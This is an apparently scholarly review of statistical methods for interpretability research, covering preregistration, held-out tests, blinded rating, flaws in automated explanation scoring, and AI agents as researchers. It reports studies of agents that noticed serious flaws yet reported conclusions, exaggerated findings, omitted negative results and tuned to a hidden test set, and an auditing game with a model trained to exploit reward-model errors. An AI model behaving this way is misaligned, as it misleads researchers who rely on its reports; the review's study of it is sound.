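*A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* (Bugaud, ICML 2026) proposes making preregistration part of a standard procedure for interpretability research called Predict-Intervene-Validate. Researchers would first derive a prediction from the proposed mechanism, register it, and test it on models they haven't seen. They would then intervene on the mechanism, and finally check whether the claim holds under new conditions without adjusting any settings. Bugaud tried this on small recurrent networks.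 The registered test for the mechanism had an AUC of 0.97 on 300 newly trained networks, but 13 of the 15 hypotheses Bugaud considered missed their registered thresholds.

Two further studies published their tallies. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), a study of why merged models fail, attached a confidence level to each of 14 predictions. In *Located but Not Releasable*, all three first-stage criteria failed, and the researchers used each failure to design the next stage.

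| Study | Registered | Held | Failed | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Sreedhar | 42 | 22 | 12 | 8 |
| *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* | 14 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Bugaud | 15 | 2 | 13 | 0 |
| *Located but Not Releasable*, first stage | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The rates aren't comparable, because researchers can register safe predictions or bold ones. The table shows that researchers often fail to predict their own results, which readers rarely learn from an ordinary paper. It doesn't show that preregistration changed what these researchers reported, since people who publish their failed predictions may be unusually candid anyway. To measure the effect, someone would have to compare registered interpretability studies with similar unregistered ones, as Scheel and colleagues did for psychology.

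### Exploratory research

One objection is that most interpretability research is exploratory. A researcher who opens a new SAE for the first time doesn't know what she will find, and a list of predictions would be guesswork. It might also stop her from following up something unexpected.

Vaccaro replies that preregistration allows exploration and only requires researchers to label it. She argues that a surprising result is more credible if researchers label it as exploratory and then confirm it in a registered study than if they present it as expected. Shi and colleagues did this with one of their results, which they derived after a first experiment on image classifiers and then tested in a second, preregistered experiment.

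A researcher can also preregister one experiment inside an exploratory project. In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026), the researchers wrote a dated plan before every experiment that cost money, stating what they would do if the result was null or unwelcome. Two of these plans led to outcomes that they "would have preferred not to fire", and in one case they cancelled a planned launch.

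Preregistration adds work. *Reproducibility* (2025), a paper on AI governance, cites a survey in which researchers reported that preregistration could make projects longer and more stressful, though they recommended it overall. AI conferences and journals don't require it. The objection to the extra work seems right when a researcher is first looking at a model and has no claim to defend, but it is much weaker once she writes that she has tested an explanation.

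### Looking first and registering later

To cheat at preregistration, a psychologist has to pay for a secret study first. But the sarcasm researcher could run her 100 remarks in a minute, see a score of 71, and then register a prediction of 65 or more. Nobody could tell from a public registry that she had seen the score before registering.

The economist John Horton and his colleagues see little benefit in preregistering experiments on language models when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro thinks the low cost makes preregistration more necessary, because expense no longer limits how many versions a researcher tries. She ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate toward it. Depending on the version, language models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse. Her template therefore asks researchers to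 disclose earlier attempts and confirm that they haven't started collecting data. This helps honest researchers who might otherwise forget how much they tried. It can't stop someone from lying, although a false statement on record is riskier than saying nothing.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a plan that doesn't depend on the researcher's honesty. She refines her procedure on current models, then registers it along with a rule for which future models qualify. She runs the test on the first qualifying model released afterward. She can't try the test on that model beforehand, because nobody outside the company that develops it has access before its release.

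They tested the idea on two tasks in which any effect had to be false. In one, a language model judged whether each of 100 peer reviews from 2020 was written by AI, and they assumed that none was. In the other, it judged which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories. The later day had fewer about half the time. They tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models. Fourteen of the models came out before March 25, 2026, when Thomas and colleagues registered their own experiment, and six came out after. They counted a combination as p-hacked if the model labeled at least 3% of reviews as AI-written or picked the later day at least 53% of the time.

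Across all 20 models, the false effect disappeared on the next model in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews (74%) and 32 of 44 for the diaries (73%). These totals include the registered experiment, where seven combinations had produced a false effect on the last model released before the registration. Six of the seven did not produce it on the first qualifying model, Grok 4.20. The average wait for a new model would have been about two weeks.

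This is direct evidence that preregistration can change results in machine learning, but chance could explain most of the diary figure. A model that picked days at random would reach 53 out of 100 about 31% of the time. If every false effect were luck, 69% would disappear on the next model, which is close to the 73% that Thomas and colleagues observed. The protocol would still be useful in that case, because researchers who p-hack often keep lucky results. But the experiment provides little evidence about whether a prompt that reliably biases one model would also bias the next. Thomas and colleagues also found high rates at most other thresholds, but this doesn't settle the question, because lucky results would rarely recur at a stricter threshold either.

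The study was about language models that label text, so interpretability would need a different version of the plan. The sarcasm researcher could register the claim that the next open model in a family will also have a sarcasm direction. She would need a rule for finding the layer, because the new model may have more than 12 layers. Registering a claim about a future model would not let her explain the one she already has. For that, she would need prompts that don't exist yet, which a colleague could write after she registers.

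### Changing the plan

Plans often go wrong. Suppose the sarcasm researcher's direction sorts 64 of the 100 remarks correctly, one short of success. She then notices that three of the remarks, all misclassified, end in an exclamation mark instead of a full stop, so the position she planned to use doesn't exist in them. Dropping them is sensible, and it raises the score to 64 out of 97, or 66%.

Rubin (2025), in *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy*, argues that sensible changes of this kind defeat the purpose of preregistration. As with forking paths, the false-positive rate depends on what the researcher would have done with different data. If she may improve her plan whenever the data reveal a problem, nobody can calculate how often she would get a positive result by chance. Rubin concludes that a plan that allows such changes is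 no more transparent in this respect than no plan.

The strictest policy on deviations from a preregistration is to allow none. *What Does a Harness Repair?* registered a rule that any recorded deviation would make every claim "descriptive only". Its fourth study had one deviation, so the paper doesn't describe any of that study's predictions as confirmed or refuted. This rule protects the error rate, but one small accident can rule out every confirmatory conclusion.

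An easier answer is to report both analyses. The planned score of 64 out of 100 keeps its known error rate, and under the researcher's plan it means a weaker effect than she predicted. The 66% figure is exploratory. This works as long as the planned analysis still makes sense. If a bug had ruined it, she would have only the improved version, and Rubin's criticism would apply in full. She could then register the improved version and test it on 100 new remarks.

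Vaccaro's template allows staged designs, in which the researcher decides in advance how she will respond to particular results. For example, if pilot accuracy is above 90%, she will switch to a harder set of questions that she has already written. Li and Sreedhar handled an unforeseen question with a dated amendment. When adding supporting examples failed to restore the rule, they wondered whether the examples had come too late in training. They registered a new prediction before running the new experiment, then put all the examples before the point where the rule usually collapsed. The rule still did not recover.

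### Precise plans for vague theories

A researcher can follow her plan and still learn almost nothing if her prediction was bound to come true. Rubin explains this using two accounts of what makes a test severe. In the philosopher Deborah Mayo's account, a severe test is one that a false hypothesis would probably fail. Selective reporting makes it easier for a false hypothesis to pass, so it helps to know what the researcher planned.

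Karl Popper measured severity differently, by dividing two probabilities:

p(e | h and b) / p(e | b)

Here e is the evidence, h the hypothesis and b the background knowledge that everyone accepts. A test is severe if the evidence is much more probable with the hypothesis than without it. Suppose the sarcasm researcher predicts that a probe will read sarcasm from the activations better than chance. Probes can read some information about almost anything, so the two probabilities might be, to use invented numbers, 0.99 and 0.95, a ratio of about 1.04. If she predicts instead that her direction will separate sarcasm from sincere hostility, they might be 0.8 and 0.2, a ratio of 4. The formula doesn't include when she wrote either prediction. Rubin concludes that preregistration doesn't help anyone judge severity in Popper's sense.

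Popper didn't worry much about biased researchers, because he expected their colleagues to be eager to refute them. That may be too much to expect in interpretability, where checking other people's work brings little reward. Readers also need an honest account of the evidence to apply Popper's formula. If they hear about a score of 15 out of 20 but not about the other 35 sites, they will think the score more surprising than it was. Preregistration can therefore help readers apply Popper's test, although it can't make a weak prediction strong.

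Philosophers have a related debate about predictivism, the view that a theory gains more support from facts it predicted than from facts already known when someone devised it. On a moderate version, the timing matters only because it shows that nobody could have adjusted the theory to fit the facts. A vague theory benefits little from this, since it would have fitted almost any facts without adjustment.

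*Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026), subtitled "A Preregistered Reversal", reports a study of Google's Gemma in which the researchers fixed their hypotheses, analysis and threshold before inspecting the data. Holonomy is a geometric measure of how much a direction turns when it travels around a closed loop. The researchers say the result is trustworthy because they preregistered the study. Preregistration is good evidence that they didn't steer the analysis toward the answer they wanted, but it doesn't show whether holonomy reveals anything about how Gemma uses its features.

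## Held-out data and blinded evaluation

To preregister a test, a researcher has to name the layer, feature and threshold she will use, and she usually can't do that before looking at some data. So she splits the data, makes all her choices on one part, and then measures the result once on the other, held-out part.

### Choosing on one set and measuring on another

The sarcasm researcher needs three sets of remarks. She uses the first to compute a direction at each of the 36 sites, and the second to pick the best direction and set the threshold above which a reading counts as sarcastic. She then runs the chosen direction once on the third set and reports that score, whatever it is. If she were using SAE features, she would rank thousands of them on the second set and test only the best one on the third.

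Her score will usually drop between the second set and the third. Suppose a direction at one of the 36 sites sorts 70% of remarks correctly, and directions at the other 35 do no better than chance. The table shows the average results, assuming luck is independent across sites.

| Remarks in the second set | Chance that she picks the real site | Winner's average score on the second set | Winner's average score on the third set |
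|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 39% | 76% | 58% |
| 50 | 76% | 71% | 65% |
| 100 | 96% | 70% | 69% |

With the 20 remarks she used, she picks a worthless site more often than not. Testing on the third set keeps her from reporting an inflated 76%, but it doesn't help her find the real site. If she picked a worthless one, she would score about 50% and might conclude that the model has no sarcasm direction. A failed test after a search using so few remarks is therefore weak evidence that there is nothing to find.

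She can't use the same remark both to choose a site and to test it. If remarks are scarce, she can use cross-validation, which means splitting them into, say, five parts, choosing a site on four and measuring on the fifth, then repeating until each part has been the test. But the rounds may pick different sites, so the average score describes her method of choosing a site, not any particular site. Writing more remarks is better, and she can usually do that.

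In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used one set of sentences to find circuits of SAE features for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, and a held-out set to test them. In the test, they replaced everything outside the circuit with its average activation and measured how much of the model's performance remained. Feature circuits with fewer than 100 nodes preserved most of it, while circuits of ordinary neurons needed about 1,500 nodes to preserve half.

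They left the model's first two layers out of this test because components there mostly respond to specific words, and the held-out sentences contained different words. That is reasonable, but it left the early part of each circuit untested on new data. They also had to keep the one circuit they explained in detail small enough to annotate by hand, and its 86 nodes preserved only 21% of the model's performance.

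### What to hold out

New data can differ from the old data a little or a lot, and each row of this table is a harder test than the one above it.

| What is new | What she carries over unchanged | What a good score makes unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| Remarks from the same templates | Direction, site and threshold | A lucky pick among the 36 sites |
| Templates | Direction, site and threshold | A direction that follows one phrase, such as "Great, another" |
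| Random seeds for training the model | Her procedure for finding a site | A quirk of one training run |
| Models | Her procedure, with each layer given as a share of the model's depth | A quirk of one architecture or training dataset |

A common mistake is to shuffle all the remarks and then split them. "Great, another meeting" may end up in the second set and "Great, another form" in the third, so a direction that detects only "Great, another" passes the test. She should assign whole templates to one set or the other.

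In the last two rows she can't reuse the direction, because a retrained network arranges its activations differently. She has to choose a new site in each network using remarks set aside for that purpose, then measure it on remarks she hasn't used. She is therefore testing the claim that her procedure finds a sarcasm direction in networks of this kind.

### How a held-out set wears out

Held-out data gives a fair test only once. Suppose the researcher scores 54 on her 100 held-out remarks, adjusts her method, and tries again on the same 100. If she tries 20 independent versions that are all no better than chance, the best will average about 59. A score of 59 would be significant in a single test, and there is about a 60% chance that at least one of the 20 versions reaches it.

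Real versions of a method resemble each other, so trying 20 of them does less damage than random tries would. But she probably also reads the remarks that her direction got wrong and changes the method to correct those errors, which fits it to these particular remarks faster than random tries would. Once a result on the third set influences a choice, that set becomes part of the second.

She could give the held-out remarks to a colleague, who runs one test and tells her only the score. She could also write a fresh set for the final version. Neither solves the problem for a public test set, because even a team that looks at it only once can build on what earlier teams learned from it. For example, most people who would design a new circuit method already know the sentences about John and Mary that researchers use to study indirect object identification.

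### Hiding the source from raters

Testing on new remarks doesn't prevent bias if the person judging the results knows what they are supposed to show. In a blinded evaluation, people judge results without knowing which method or hypothesis produced them. The sarcasm researcher could steer 50 replies with her direction and 50 with a random one, then have a colleague shuffle them and remove the labels. Someone who knows that a reply came from the sarcasm direction may hear a sneer in "Sure, that should help" that they wouldn't hear otherwise.

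The best-known blinded ratings in SAE research come from Google DeepMind's *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024), which tested whether a gated SAE's features were easier to interpret than a standard SAE's. The gated design separates deciding which features are active from estimating how active they are. Five raters judged 150 features from Pythia-2.8B, and seven judged 192 from Gemma-7B. The raters saw the features in random order, without knowing which SAE, layer or site each came from. For each feature, they wrote an explanation if they could find one and answered "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" to whether it was interpretable. The raters did know the site for features from Gemma's attention layers, which they judged in a separate batch because of a debugging problem.

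With "No" scored as 0, "Maybe" as 1 and "Yes" as 2, the new design averaged 0.13 higher, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26 and p = 0.060. Rajamanoharan and colleagues concluded that its features were at least comparable, but couldn't say whether they were better. They had invented the design and were testing only for an improvement, so a few generous ratings could have pushed p below 0.05, but blinding made it hard for anyone to favor the new design.

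Researchers later used almost the same procedure to compare three SAE designs, including a newer one called JumpReLU, on Gemma 2 9B. Five raters each judged one feature from each of 81 SAEs, and the three designs got similar ratings. But each design had only 135 ratings, so the study could easily have missed a difference of 10 percentage points in the share of "Yes" answers.

Other SAE papers used looser methods. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024), two co-authors judged 30 randomly chosen features per SAE. They rated 80% interpretable on average across the 12 layers of GPT-2 Small, with individual layers ranging from 60% to 97%. Choosing features at random rules out cherry-picking, and Kissane and colleagues warn that the sample is small and that human judgment may be flawed. With 30 features, the true figure for the 60%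 layer could plausibly be from 42% to 75%. A bigger problem is that the two raters were judging their own SAEs and had nothing to compare them with.

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, raters scored units for interpretability from 0 to 100. Random neurons averaged 32.6, random SAE features 52.8, and features from the circuits 62.3 for one task and 81.5 for another. The paper calls the raters crowdworkers, but they were machine-learning researchers from the Slack channel of ARENA, a training program in AI safety. Marks and colleagues accept that this influenced the results. The raters had probably heard that SAE features are easier to interpret than neurons, and the paper doesn't describe any attempt to hide which units were neurons and which were features.

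Raters with no stake in SAEs are easy to hire. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) used Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to evaluate explanations of neurons, paying them $0.05 for each 15-second task, or about $12 an hour. The workers had to be in the United States and have over 10,000 approved tasks. Such raters may miss subtle patterns that a researcher would recognize, such as a feature that tracks grammar, although experts miss these too. Marks and colleagues noticed that their raters often labeled a feature by topic and overlooked its grammatical role.

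### What blinding leaves exposed

Hiding the method from raters protects a comparison between methods, but not the overall level of the scores. Raters who expect SAE features to make sense will say "Yes" too often for every SAE. The difference between two designs may still be valid, but a claim such as "80% of features are interpretable" is unreliable.

Raters can also infer the method from the material itself. An SAE feature's activation is zero on most tokens and never negative. Marks and colleagues show a neuron that activates positively on tokens starting with a capital letter and negatively on many others. A rater who has seen a few SAE features and a few neurons could tell them apart without labels. Strong steering often makes text incoherent, so a rater can guess that a garbled reply came from a steered model.

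Blinded raters, like unblinded ones, can miss what a feature does at lower activations if they see mostly top-activating examples. Rajamanoharan and colleagues asked their raters to find an explanation that fit the highest activations in particular. A feature that fires most strongly on sarcasm but more often on sincere praise could be labeled "sarcasm" and still get an honest "Yes" from all five raters.

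A researcher can measure some of this bias by adding decoys, which are random texts presented as a feature's top examples and mixed in with the real ones. If raters find a theme in 80% of the real sets and 30% of the decoys, she knows roughly how much of the 80% to distrust. She can also ask raters to predict which texts activate the feature, as the forced-choice experiments did with images, because a prediction can be wrong.

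### Automated scores as a held-out test

Researchers can't rate millions of features by hand, so they now use language models. One model, the explainer, reads texts on which a feature fires and writes a short explanation. Another, the scorer, uses the explanation to make predictions about the feature.

| Method | What the scorer sees | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The explanation and a text | How strongly the feature fires on each token |
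| Detection | The explanation and a text | Whether the feature fires anywhere in the text |
| Fuzzing | The explanation and a text with some tokens marked | Whether the marked tokens fit the explanation |

The score for simulation is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. The score for detection and fuzzing is often balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on texts where the feature fires and accuracy on texts where it doesn't. Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

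Scoring an explanation on texts the explainer hasn't seen is a held-out test. An explanation that only describes the top 20 examples should do badly on the next 20. In practice, the texts used for explaining and testing can overlap. In the comparison of the three SAE designs, Google's Gemini Flash predicted activations on the same texts it had used to write the explanations. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found a smaller overlap in delphi, a widely used open-source tool. Delphi gives the explainer 10 of the 50 test examples it draws for each feature.

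### Good scores without the explanation

Chen's main finding is more serious, because it affects examples the explainer has never seen. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE features, stores the results of many fuzzing tests. For 500 random features of GPT-2 Small, the texts on which the feature fires are 17-token snippets cut around the strongest activation, which therefore falls on the middle token in 91.3% of them. The fuzzing software marks the tokens where the feature fires strongly, so it nearly always marks the middle one. In the other texts, it marks tokens using a fixed random procedure that almost never picks the middle.

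Someone could therefore pass the test by answering "yes" whenever the middle token is marked, without reading the explanation or even the text. Chen compared the scores of rules like this with the language models' published scores.

| Test data | Rule that ignores the explanation | Rule's score | Language models' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia fuzzing, GPT-2 Small | Is the middle token marked? | 0.979 | 0.838 |
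| Neuronpedia fuzzing, GPT-2 Small | Does the number of marks differ from the fixed number on texts where the feature is silent? | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia fuzzing, Gemma 2 2B | The same question about the number of marks | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| OpenAI's simulation data for GPT-2 XL neurons | Is this one of the first five texts in the file? | 0.227 | 0.160 |

The last row is a correlation and the others are balanced accuracies. The rule works there because OpenAI's files list each neuron's five strongest texts first.

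The 0.979 score is uncertain because it relies on reconstructed marks. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the software's code and had to infer which version had run. If the marks on the silent texts were in random positions, the rule would score 0.880, and its advantage over the language models would no longer be significant. The rule that counts marks is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on their positions.

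None of this shows that the language models used these shortcuts. GPT-4 never had access to the order of OpenAI's files. In the Neuronpedia data, the middle-token rule gave the wrong answer on only 16 of each scorer's texts, and the scorers mostly got those right. They tended to be more accurate on features where counting marks worked well, perhaps because they used the count or because some features are easier. Either way, a score of 0.838 isn't evidence that an explanation is good, because a rule that doesn't use the explanation scores higher.

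### Chen's preregistered tests

Chen then tested whether the flaw changes which features look well explained, after first writing down a decision rule. Jev, a commercial model that chooses between fixed answers instead of writing text, scored each of 49 features twice, once on Neuronpedia's snippets and once on longer passages of ordinary web text that Chen had cut so that the peak could fall anywhere. Under the rule, the flaw counted as harmful if the snippet scores tracked the middle-token pattern more closely than they tracked the scores on ordinary text.

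The correlation with the pattern was 0.512, lower than the 0.732 correlation with the ordinary-text scores, and Chen reports the registered verdict, "geometry confound present, ranking harm not shown". The average score fell from 0.478 on the snippets to 0.331 on ordinary text, but that comparison wasn't preregistered, and the two sets also differ in length and mix of texts. Chen acknowledges that a test on one scorer and 49 features could also miss a moderate reshuffling of the ranking.

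Another registered test had a badly chosen decision rule. Chen trained a small network on the snippets of 360 features to predict which tokens fire, given the explanation. Chen expected a network that relied on shortcuts to keep at least half its score when the explanation was blank. It kept only 12%, so under the registered rule Chen had not shown a shortcut. But the network had never seen a blank explanation in training, and may have failed because the input was unfamiliar. When Chen trained the same network without any explanations, it reached 83% of the full score.

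The full network scored 0.526 in a held-out test on 100 features it hadn't trained on, but 0.193 on ordinary text. The snippets for those 100 features had the same layout as the training snippets, so a network that had learned the layout could still do well on the test.

Chen has promised to release the preregistrations on publication, so until then readers have to take the dates on trust. Most of the fuzzing results are easy to check without them, because the data are public.

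The flaw can be fixed. On the ordinary text, the best rule based on position alone scored 0.015. Jev scored 0.331 with the right explanations and 0.013 with explanations shuffled between features, so its score depended on them. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, scored 0.194 with the right explanations and 0.019 with shuffled ones. Chen recommends that every score be reported with the score of the best rule that ignores the explanation. The sarcasm researcher could do this in an afternoon, and testing with shuffled explanations takes even less work.

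### Games with a planted answer

Blinded raters and automated scorers can agree on a wrong explanation, because nobody has the correct answer to compare it with. In an auditing game, the organizers know the correct answer because they train the model to have a hidden property. They then ask teams who don't know what the property is to find it.

Samuel Marks, who led the work on *Sparse Feature Circuits*, later led a game of this kind at Anthropic, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). The organizers taught a language model about errors in reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of those errors. The model also exploited errors that it had read about but had never been trained to exploit. This was a held-out test of the planted objective, and it suggests that the model had learned a general aim of pleasing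 reward models as well as specific habits. Lindsey and colleagues' model that told people to call 9-1-1 had similar training.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective or how the organizers had trained it. Three found the objective by using SAEs, trying to provoke revealing behavior, and searching the training data. The fourth team, which could message the model but had no access to its weights or training data, did not find it.

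This is better evidence than a persuasive figure, because the teams could have been wrong and one of them failed. It is weaker evidence about which tools work. The three successful teams had access to both the network's internals and its training data, so the game can't separate what interpretability contributed from what they learned by reading the data. The sample of four teams is also very small. If access made no difference and exactly one team was bound to fail, it would have been the team without access a quarter of the time.

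A planted objective may also be easier to find than a natural one. The organizers used written descriptions of the reward models' errors to teach the model, so a team that searched the training data could find the objective partly spelled out. An objective that a model learned by accident would probably leave no such description. It might also be vaguer or mixed with others, so two careful teams could describe it differently without either being clearly wrong. The teams also knew they were looking for something concerning, while an auditor of an ordinary model has to consider that there may be nothing to find. Organizers could test for false alarms by including models with no planted objective, without telling the teams which ones they are.

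## AI agents as researchers and checkers

The teams in the auditing game planned their own investigations, but researchers can now hand a whole project to an AI agent, a language model that writes and runs code, reads the results and decides what to try next. Given trained SAEs, an agent could run all 4,320 analyses in the sarcasm study in an afternoon, which creates far more opportunities for a good figure to appear by chance. However, software can also save every command the agent runs and every result it gets. Nobody has such a record of a person's research, which includes plots they glanced at and ideas they dropped before writing anything down.

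### Convincing results from cheap search

Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026) argue in *Phantom Evidence* that generative AI weakens the link between looking convincing and being true. They measure this link with a likelihood ratio, which compares how often true and false findings look convincing. Language models learn to write text that people find plausible, so even a false finding can come with a fluent explanation. Running many analyses and reporting the best one weakens the link further. If a false idea looks convincing in a single analysis with probability γ, the chance that it looks convincing in at least one of m independent analyses is 1 − (1 − γ)^m, as with any multiple comparisons. In their illustration, a true finding looks convincing 90% of the time and γ is 1/50, close to the 2.1% chance that a worthless direction sorts at least 15 of 20 prompts correctly by chance. With 20 analyses,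 the case they work out, a false idea's chance of looking convincing rises from 2% to about 33%.

| Analyses tried | Chance that a false idea looks convincing | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 45 |
| 20 | 33% | 2.7 |
| 35 | 51% | 1.8 |
| 200 | 98% | 0.9 |

A reader who sees only the selected analysis will think the ratio is 45 or higher. Kamitani and Shirakawa call the excess "phantom evidence". After 200 attempts, a convincing result provides almost no evidence about whether the idea is true.

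A harder test can make passing strong evidence again. Some systems reconstruct the picture a person is looking at from brain scans, and the image generator makes nearly every reconstruction look realistic. Suppose 95% of genuine reconstructions look realistic and so do 90% of spurious ones. A genuine reconstruction is then only about 1.06 times as likely as a spurious one to look realistic. If the test is instead to use the reconstruction to pick the true picture out of 100 candidates, a genuine one might succeed 90% of the time and a spurious one 1%, which would make the genuine one 90 times as likely to pass.

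These numbers are all illustrative, and Kamitani and Shirakawa ran no experiment on agents. They also concede that m has no unique value when nobody can list the possible analyses. Their argument explains why a result is hard to interpret without a count of attempts, but it doesn't show how often agents produce false findings.

### Flaws that agents noticed and reported past

In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 100 research tasks to each of eight agents, which differed in their language model or the software around it. The tasks came from published science in seven fields, and the agents did not see the published answers. Another AI agent then searched the code, data and logs from all 800 runs for 45 kinds of failure.

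In 82.5% of the runs, the agent found a serious flaw while reviewing its own work and still reported its conclusion. In 78.1%, it exaggerated its findings and left out negative results or failed attempts.

In one case that Fei and colleagues classify as confirmation bias, an agent generated synthetic "slip" data and trained models to classify it. No model exceeded 85% accuracy, so the agent reported that its hypothesis was refuted. In its discussion, the agent called it "plausible" that the synthetic data were harder than real data, but it dismissed the idea for reasons that didn't address it, such as a comparison between two dissimilar types of model. An earlier version of its data, with stronger signals, had given 100% accuracy. The agent may have had a good reason to make the task harder, since a task that a model solves perfectly can't separate good models from better ones, but the difficulty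 it chose then determined the result. The agent protected its belief that the hypothesis had failed, so confirmation bias can also favor a negative conclusion.

Another agent reported that a simple model predicted a building's heating and cooling load 22.4% better than a neural network did, but the network had learned almost nothing. In its own review, the agent called the comparison "uninterpretable", yet it opened its abstract with the 22.4% figure. A third agent sent 128 submissions to the program that scored answers on the hidden test set and kept the thresholds that did best there, so the test set no longer served as held-out data.

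The percentages depend on the AI judge's accuracy. On 50 runs that human experts had labeled, the experts agreed with about 85% of the failures the judge reported, and the judge found about 81% of the failures the experts had marked. The experts had refined the list of failures on those same runs, so agreement may be lower on the other 750. Fei and colleagues also have less confidence in labels that require a judgment about the agent's reasoning, and the 82.5% figure is based on one of these labels.

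No human researchers attempted the tasks, so the study doesn't show that agents are worse than people. A person who notices a broken baseline might fix it, or might leave it out of the paper so that readers never learn of it. The agents at least wrote the flaw down. The tasks came from general science, and agents might do better or worse on interpretability.

### Agents that explain networks

Researchers can test agents on networks whose mechanisms are already known. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* with 84 small transformers trained to follow known programs, such as counting or sorting. They told the agent which components formed the circuit. For each component, the agent examined the activations, proposed a role and ran an intervention to test its proposal. If the test refuted the proposal,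 the agent tried another.

Of the four language models tried in this system, the best at labeling components chose the right one of five role labels 79% of the time, and the best at describing whole circuits got 83% of them right. The stronger models usually started with sensible hypotheses, and most of their failures came later, from incomplete test plans, code that didn't run or questions they left unresolved. Only 52% of GPT-5.4's attempts to run code succeeded.

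The 79% should be compared with a baseline. The label counts suggest that attention components always had one of two labels and feedforward components always had one of the other three. If so, someone who ran no experiments and called every attention component an "aggregator" and every feedforward component a "mapper" would be right 64% of the time, compared with 67% for the weakest of the four models.

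Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) built Mechanist, a system that carries out whole interpretability projects, from hypothesis to conclusion. They gave it claims from 16 recent papers, without access to the papers or their code, and asked it to design and run its own tests. Three human experts rated its design, execution, analysis and use of data. Its average scores on these criteria ranged from 83% to 92%, about 9 to 13 points above those of Claude Code, a general coding agent.

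These scores rate how sound the experiments were, not how many of the 16 claims held up. Under one criterion, the judges considered whether the agent's conclusion matched the original paper or, if not, whether the agent had plausibly explained the difference. An agent therefore has to justify contradicting a paper but not agreeing with it. The sarcasm researcher treated her scores of 14 and 15 in the same uneven way.

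Mechanist also keeps revising its hypothesis or experiment until its verification agent rates the conclusions as reliable or the budget runs out. A solid negative result might pass verification, but if positive results pass more easily, the software has optional stopping built in.

In one of its own projects, Mechanist steered a model that writes DNA sequences so that the resulting proteins would contain more alpha helix, a spiral structure. It tried several steering strengths and kept the one that gave the most helix among valid sequences. Helix content rose from 43.8% to 56.6%, but this gain seems to have been measured on the same sequences used to choose the strength. Steering with a random feature gave 43.2%, so circular analysis probably explains little of the gain, though a test on fresh sequences would have been an easy check.

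### Re-running thirty studies

Agents can also check research. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built MechEvalAgent, which reads an interpretability study, runs its code and fills in a checklist on coherence (whether the conclusions fit the plan and the results), reproducibility, and whether the findings extend to new models or data. They applied it to 30 studies, 10 written by people and 20 produced by agents. Half of the agents' studies repeated known results, and half investigated open questions, such as how a model recognizes sarcasm.

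Over 90% of the studies had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had at least one coherence failure. Three of the researchers also applied the same checklist to the studies and found 87 issues. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and another 51 that the three had missed. The researchers took 2.2 hours per study on average, while MechEvalAgent usually took under 30 minutes for a study by an agent and about an hour for one by a person.

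One agent studied how a model predicts acronyms and reported a correlation of 0.66 between its circuit's outputs and the whole model's. MechEvalAgent got 0.72 on the full dataset. The original code had used only the first 20 examples. This didn't inflate the correlation, but the agent's report didn't mention it. The human judge found no problem with the study.

Another agent concluded that its results "strongly" supported the published circuit for indirect object identification. In its own test, the circuit had scored −4.2% of the model's performance, meaning that on average it slightly preferred the wrong name. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent was repeating what it had learned about this circuit in training.

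People still caught 20 issues that MechEvalAgent missed. In a study of multilingual instructions, for example, an agent had reported that a neuron had an effect of +0.13 across the whole task, but the figure came from translation alone. Sometimes MechEvalAgent was more accurate than the human reviewer. One person criticized an agent for switching to a different model without a reason, but the code switched models only if the first one failed to load.

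The headline figures overstate how much was wrong with the findings. Many of the reproducibility failures were code errors, such as a missing package or mismatched array sizes, which agents had often fixed in the next step. The checklist also counts duplicated code under reproducibility. MechEvalAgent ran three times on each study, and a failure in any run counted as a failure. If a check raised a false alarm 10% of the time, three independent runs would raise at least one 27% of the time.

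The human side of the comparison is also limited. The three judges had helped build the system, and only one judged each study, so we can't tell how much two people would have disagreed or whether outsiders would have accepted all 51 extra issues.

### Whether the checker is independent

To test whether results replicate, MechEvalAgent has the same model repeat the experiments in a fresh session, without the original report. This stops the second attempt from copying the first one's conclusions, but both attempts still share whatever the model learned in training. Khan and colleagues left the circuit for indirect object identification out of their benchmark because an agent might remember the published answer.

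The counts from Bai and colleagues show why independence matters. MechEvalAgent found 67 of the 87 issues that people found, or 77%. If it also found 77% of the issues the people missed, its total of 118 implies about 153 issues overall. The people and MechEvalAgent found 138 between them, so both would have missed about 15. This estimate assumes that every reported issue was real and that people and the agent miss issues independently of each other. If they tend to miss the same ones, more than 15 remain, and we can't tell from these counts how many. Two copies of one model probably share more blind spots than a person and a model do, so their agreement is weaker evidence that a study is sound.

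Shared training does less harm when the checker has to run code, because a reported correlation of 0.66 either reproduces or doesn't, whatever the checker expects. When Bai and colleagues stopped MechEvalAgent from running code, or showed it only the written report, its agreement with the human judges fell from over 80% to about 45%. Kamitani and Shirakawa similarly argue that an AI judge that sees only the finished output can't add evidence to it. The same concern applies to the language models that score explanations of SAE features.

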